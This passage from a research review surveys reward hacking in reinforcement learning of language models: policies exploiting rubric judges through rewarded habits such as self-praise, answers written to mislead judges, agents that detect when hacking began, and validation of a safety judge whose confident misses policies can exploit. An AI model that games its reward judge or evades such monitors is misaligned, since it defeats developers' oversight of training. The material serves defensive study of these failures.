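Ackermann and colleagues found similar benefits with scalar reward models. On general requests, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano judged these comparisons and had also supplied the preference labels, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

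A judge can also be wrong where its reward is flat. If it accepts nearly every fluent solution, it gives high scores to right and wrong answers alike, and a policy could settle in that flat region without encountering a steep slope. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it happen in their experiments. Wang's weaker judges would be a good test of it, since they came to accept nearly all wrong solutions.

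#### Why the KL penalty helped only sometimes

The KL penalty clearly helped the larger GSM8K policy, but Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale saw no improvement from it in their policies and trained without it by default. Gao and colleagues had found that it has much the same effect as stopping training early.

That would explain both results. In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy under the judge peaked early and then collapsed, so anything that slowed the policy's drift would have looked good at the end of the run. With the smaller policy, the collapse was milder and the KL penalty raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, about as much as accuracy varied between runs without it. The Meta and Yale runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, which gave the policies more time to reach an exploit despite the penalty. The studies also differ in their tasks and judges, and Ackermann and colleagues used a version of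 GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so run length may not be the only reason the results differ.

Neither Wang nor Lyu and colleagues used a KL penalty in their runs. A penalty might have delayed the exploitation they observed, but their experiments can't show by how much.

### Rubrics can be hacked too

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) favors rubrics as a defense against reward hacking. It argues that a reward model's most damaging errors are among the highest-scoring answers, where it has to tell excellent answers from good ones, and that a well-written rubric can make this distinction. But in the Meta and Yale experiments, policies still exploited judges without reasoning when those judges were given rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also reports policies whose scores rose more with their training judge than with a reference panel.

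It is hard to study how such hacking starts, because real judges have many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias on purpose. One judge scores the answer by the rubric, and a second checks only whether the answer has a certain habit:

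reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the habit is present, otherwise 0)

If an answer's rubric score is 0.6, adding the habit raises its reward to 1.1 without improving the answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with four different habits. In six of the eight combinations of task and habit, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score leveled off or fell. The table shows when this began.

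| Task | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | A certain layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | A certain tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

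The odds ratio compares how common a habit was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad answers had the habit, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio would be 2.25. Habits that were more common in good answers took hold sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces these habits along with answer quality.

Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea of exposure. Every habit earned the same bonus, so the policy should have found a habit sooner if that habit often appeared in answers that would have scored well without the bonus. The researchers suspect that the policy did not exploit the bias in the other two combinations because it rarely showed those habits. Unlike the odds ratio, exposure includes how common a habit is overall.

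The hacking made the policies worse at the tasks they had trained for. Without the added bias, training for instruction following raised the score on IFBench from 31.7 to 33.3. The three policies that exploited a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3. Their scores on Arena-Hard, which another language model judges, changed much less, and two of the three scored above the policy trained without the bias.

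These experiments show how a policy finds a bias, but they don't measure how biased ordinary rubric judges are. The bonus was large and available on every prompt, which made it easier to find than many real weaknesses. The policies found the habits in the same order when the researchers varied the size of the bonus.

#### Detecting hacking from the training log

Wang and colleagues used these runs to test an agent that looks for when hacking began. The agent reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a habit that might explain the difference, and counts how often that habit appears at different steps. It then narrows down when the habit quickly became more common and checks high-scoring answers from that period.

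The best version found hacking in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. General coding agents based on Claude and Qwen models also found it in all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three runs. Comparing steps over time seems to matter, because a little self-praise that would be unremarkable in one answer is suspicious when it spreads from a few answers to most of them.

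All six runs contained hacking with a single habit, so these results don't measure false alarms or how well the agent would handle several biases at once. The agent can report when hacking began but can't prevent it. A developer could use that report to return to an earlier version of the policy and change the reward.

### Using programs for parts of a rubric

A rubric often mixes criteria that a program can check with criteria that need judgment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two when training a model to answer questions about images, such as what time a clock shows.

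For a checkable criterion, the judge only copies the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The judge doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value even if the answer never stated it. For the remaining criteria, the judge sees a written reference and gives no credit, half credit or full credit. It never sees the image, because it could then work out the answer itself and overlook that the policy had not given one.

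Yu and colleagues also divide criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it scores on the additional ones.

The researchers trained the judge by reinforcement learning on labels from several stronger models, which raised its accuracy on single criteria to 95.0%, compared with 94.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone. They then tested it on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers. The table shows the judge's false-positive rates and how they changed when the researchers removed one of the protections.

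| | All protections | Judge sees the image | Judge sees the correct value | No program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| No final answer | 11.5% | 14.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to mislead the judge | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

The first row barely changes, so a test on ordinary answers would have shown almost no effect from the protections. Hiding the correct value reduces the exposure of misleading answers by about a fifth on Lyu and colleagues' measure, if the policy writes them equally often. This should slow exploitation, but the judge still accepts 18% of misleading answers.

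The best checkpoints from runs with this reward averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. The best from runs that checked only the final answer averaged 76.4% to 77.4%, and the starting model averaged 73.5%. According to Yu and colleagues, the rubric-trained policies also held their scores for longer, while the others often leveled off or declined. But the rubric reward both adds criteria and checks them more carefully, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A run with the same rubrics and an ordinary judge would show how much the protections contribute.

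### Validating a safety judge

Developers can also test a judge before training and keep checking it during training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for doing this with safety judges that return the probability that an answer is harmful. Its main example is Jev, a commercial judge that gives no written assessment. In some systems, a stronger judge rechecks only the answers that the first judge scores with low confidence, so harmful answers that the first judge passes with high confidence are never rechecked.

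The procedure has four stages:

1. Before training, developers fix the judge's question and choose a confidence threshold. In this study, at least 95% of the verdicts above the threshold had to be correct on 100 test items.
2. They test the judge on answers with human labels to see which errors it makes confidently.
3. They train a policy and have two other judges look for harmful answers that the reward judge confidently passes.
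4. People review a sample of the policy's answers.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30, but each would have missed only about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. Adding a second judge of a similar kind therefore gives less protection than the judges' separate error rates suggest.

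The third stage tracks both the number of harmful answers the judge misses and their share of all harmful answers. In a made-up example, a policy first writes 100 harmful answers per 1,000 and the judge misses 15. Later the policy writes 10 per 1,000 and the judge misses 5. The number of misses has fallen by two-thirds, but their share has risen from 15% to 50%, which on its own would look like an exploit.

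Something like this happened when Jev's probability served as the reward. The rate of missed harmful answers fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, but these answers usually made up a larger share of the harmful answers that remained. In one run, the rate fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts.

The result was different when the researchers turned the same judge's probability into a reward of 1 or 0, depending on whether it was below 50%. The rate of missed harmful answers rose in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. These policies still improved on HarmBench, a standard safety test, where the success rate of harmful requests fell from 28.7% to about 16–17%, so anyone checking only that benchmark would have missed the problem.

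The 1-or-0 reward provided a training signal less often than the probability did on harmful prompts. All eight answers earned the same reward in 92% of groups with the 1-or-0 reward, compared with 70–75% with the probability. Lee and colleagues did not establish that this difference caused the rise, and they tested the 1-or-0 version of Jev on only one base model.

The human review showed the limits of using other judges as references. Two annotators examined a sample that included answers Jev had confidently passed but one of the reference judges had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3% of those answers were harmful according to the final human labels, so the reference judge had greatly overestimated Jev's misses, though the annotators often disagreed with each other. The human labels confirmed ten confident misses, and even the strongest language models the researchers tried caught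 only one of them.

Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule before the experiments and derived the other criteria from the results, so the procedure still needs to be tested on judges and policies that were not used to design it. Some of it is cheap enough to repeat whenever the judge changes. When a new version of Jev came out, the researchers rescored all 4,324 test answers for 14 cents and found nearly the same confident misses.
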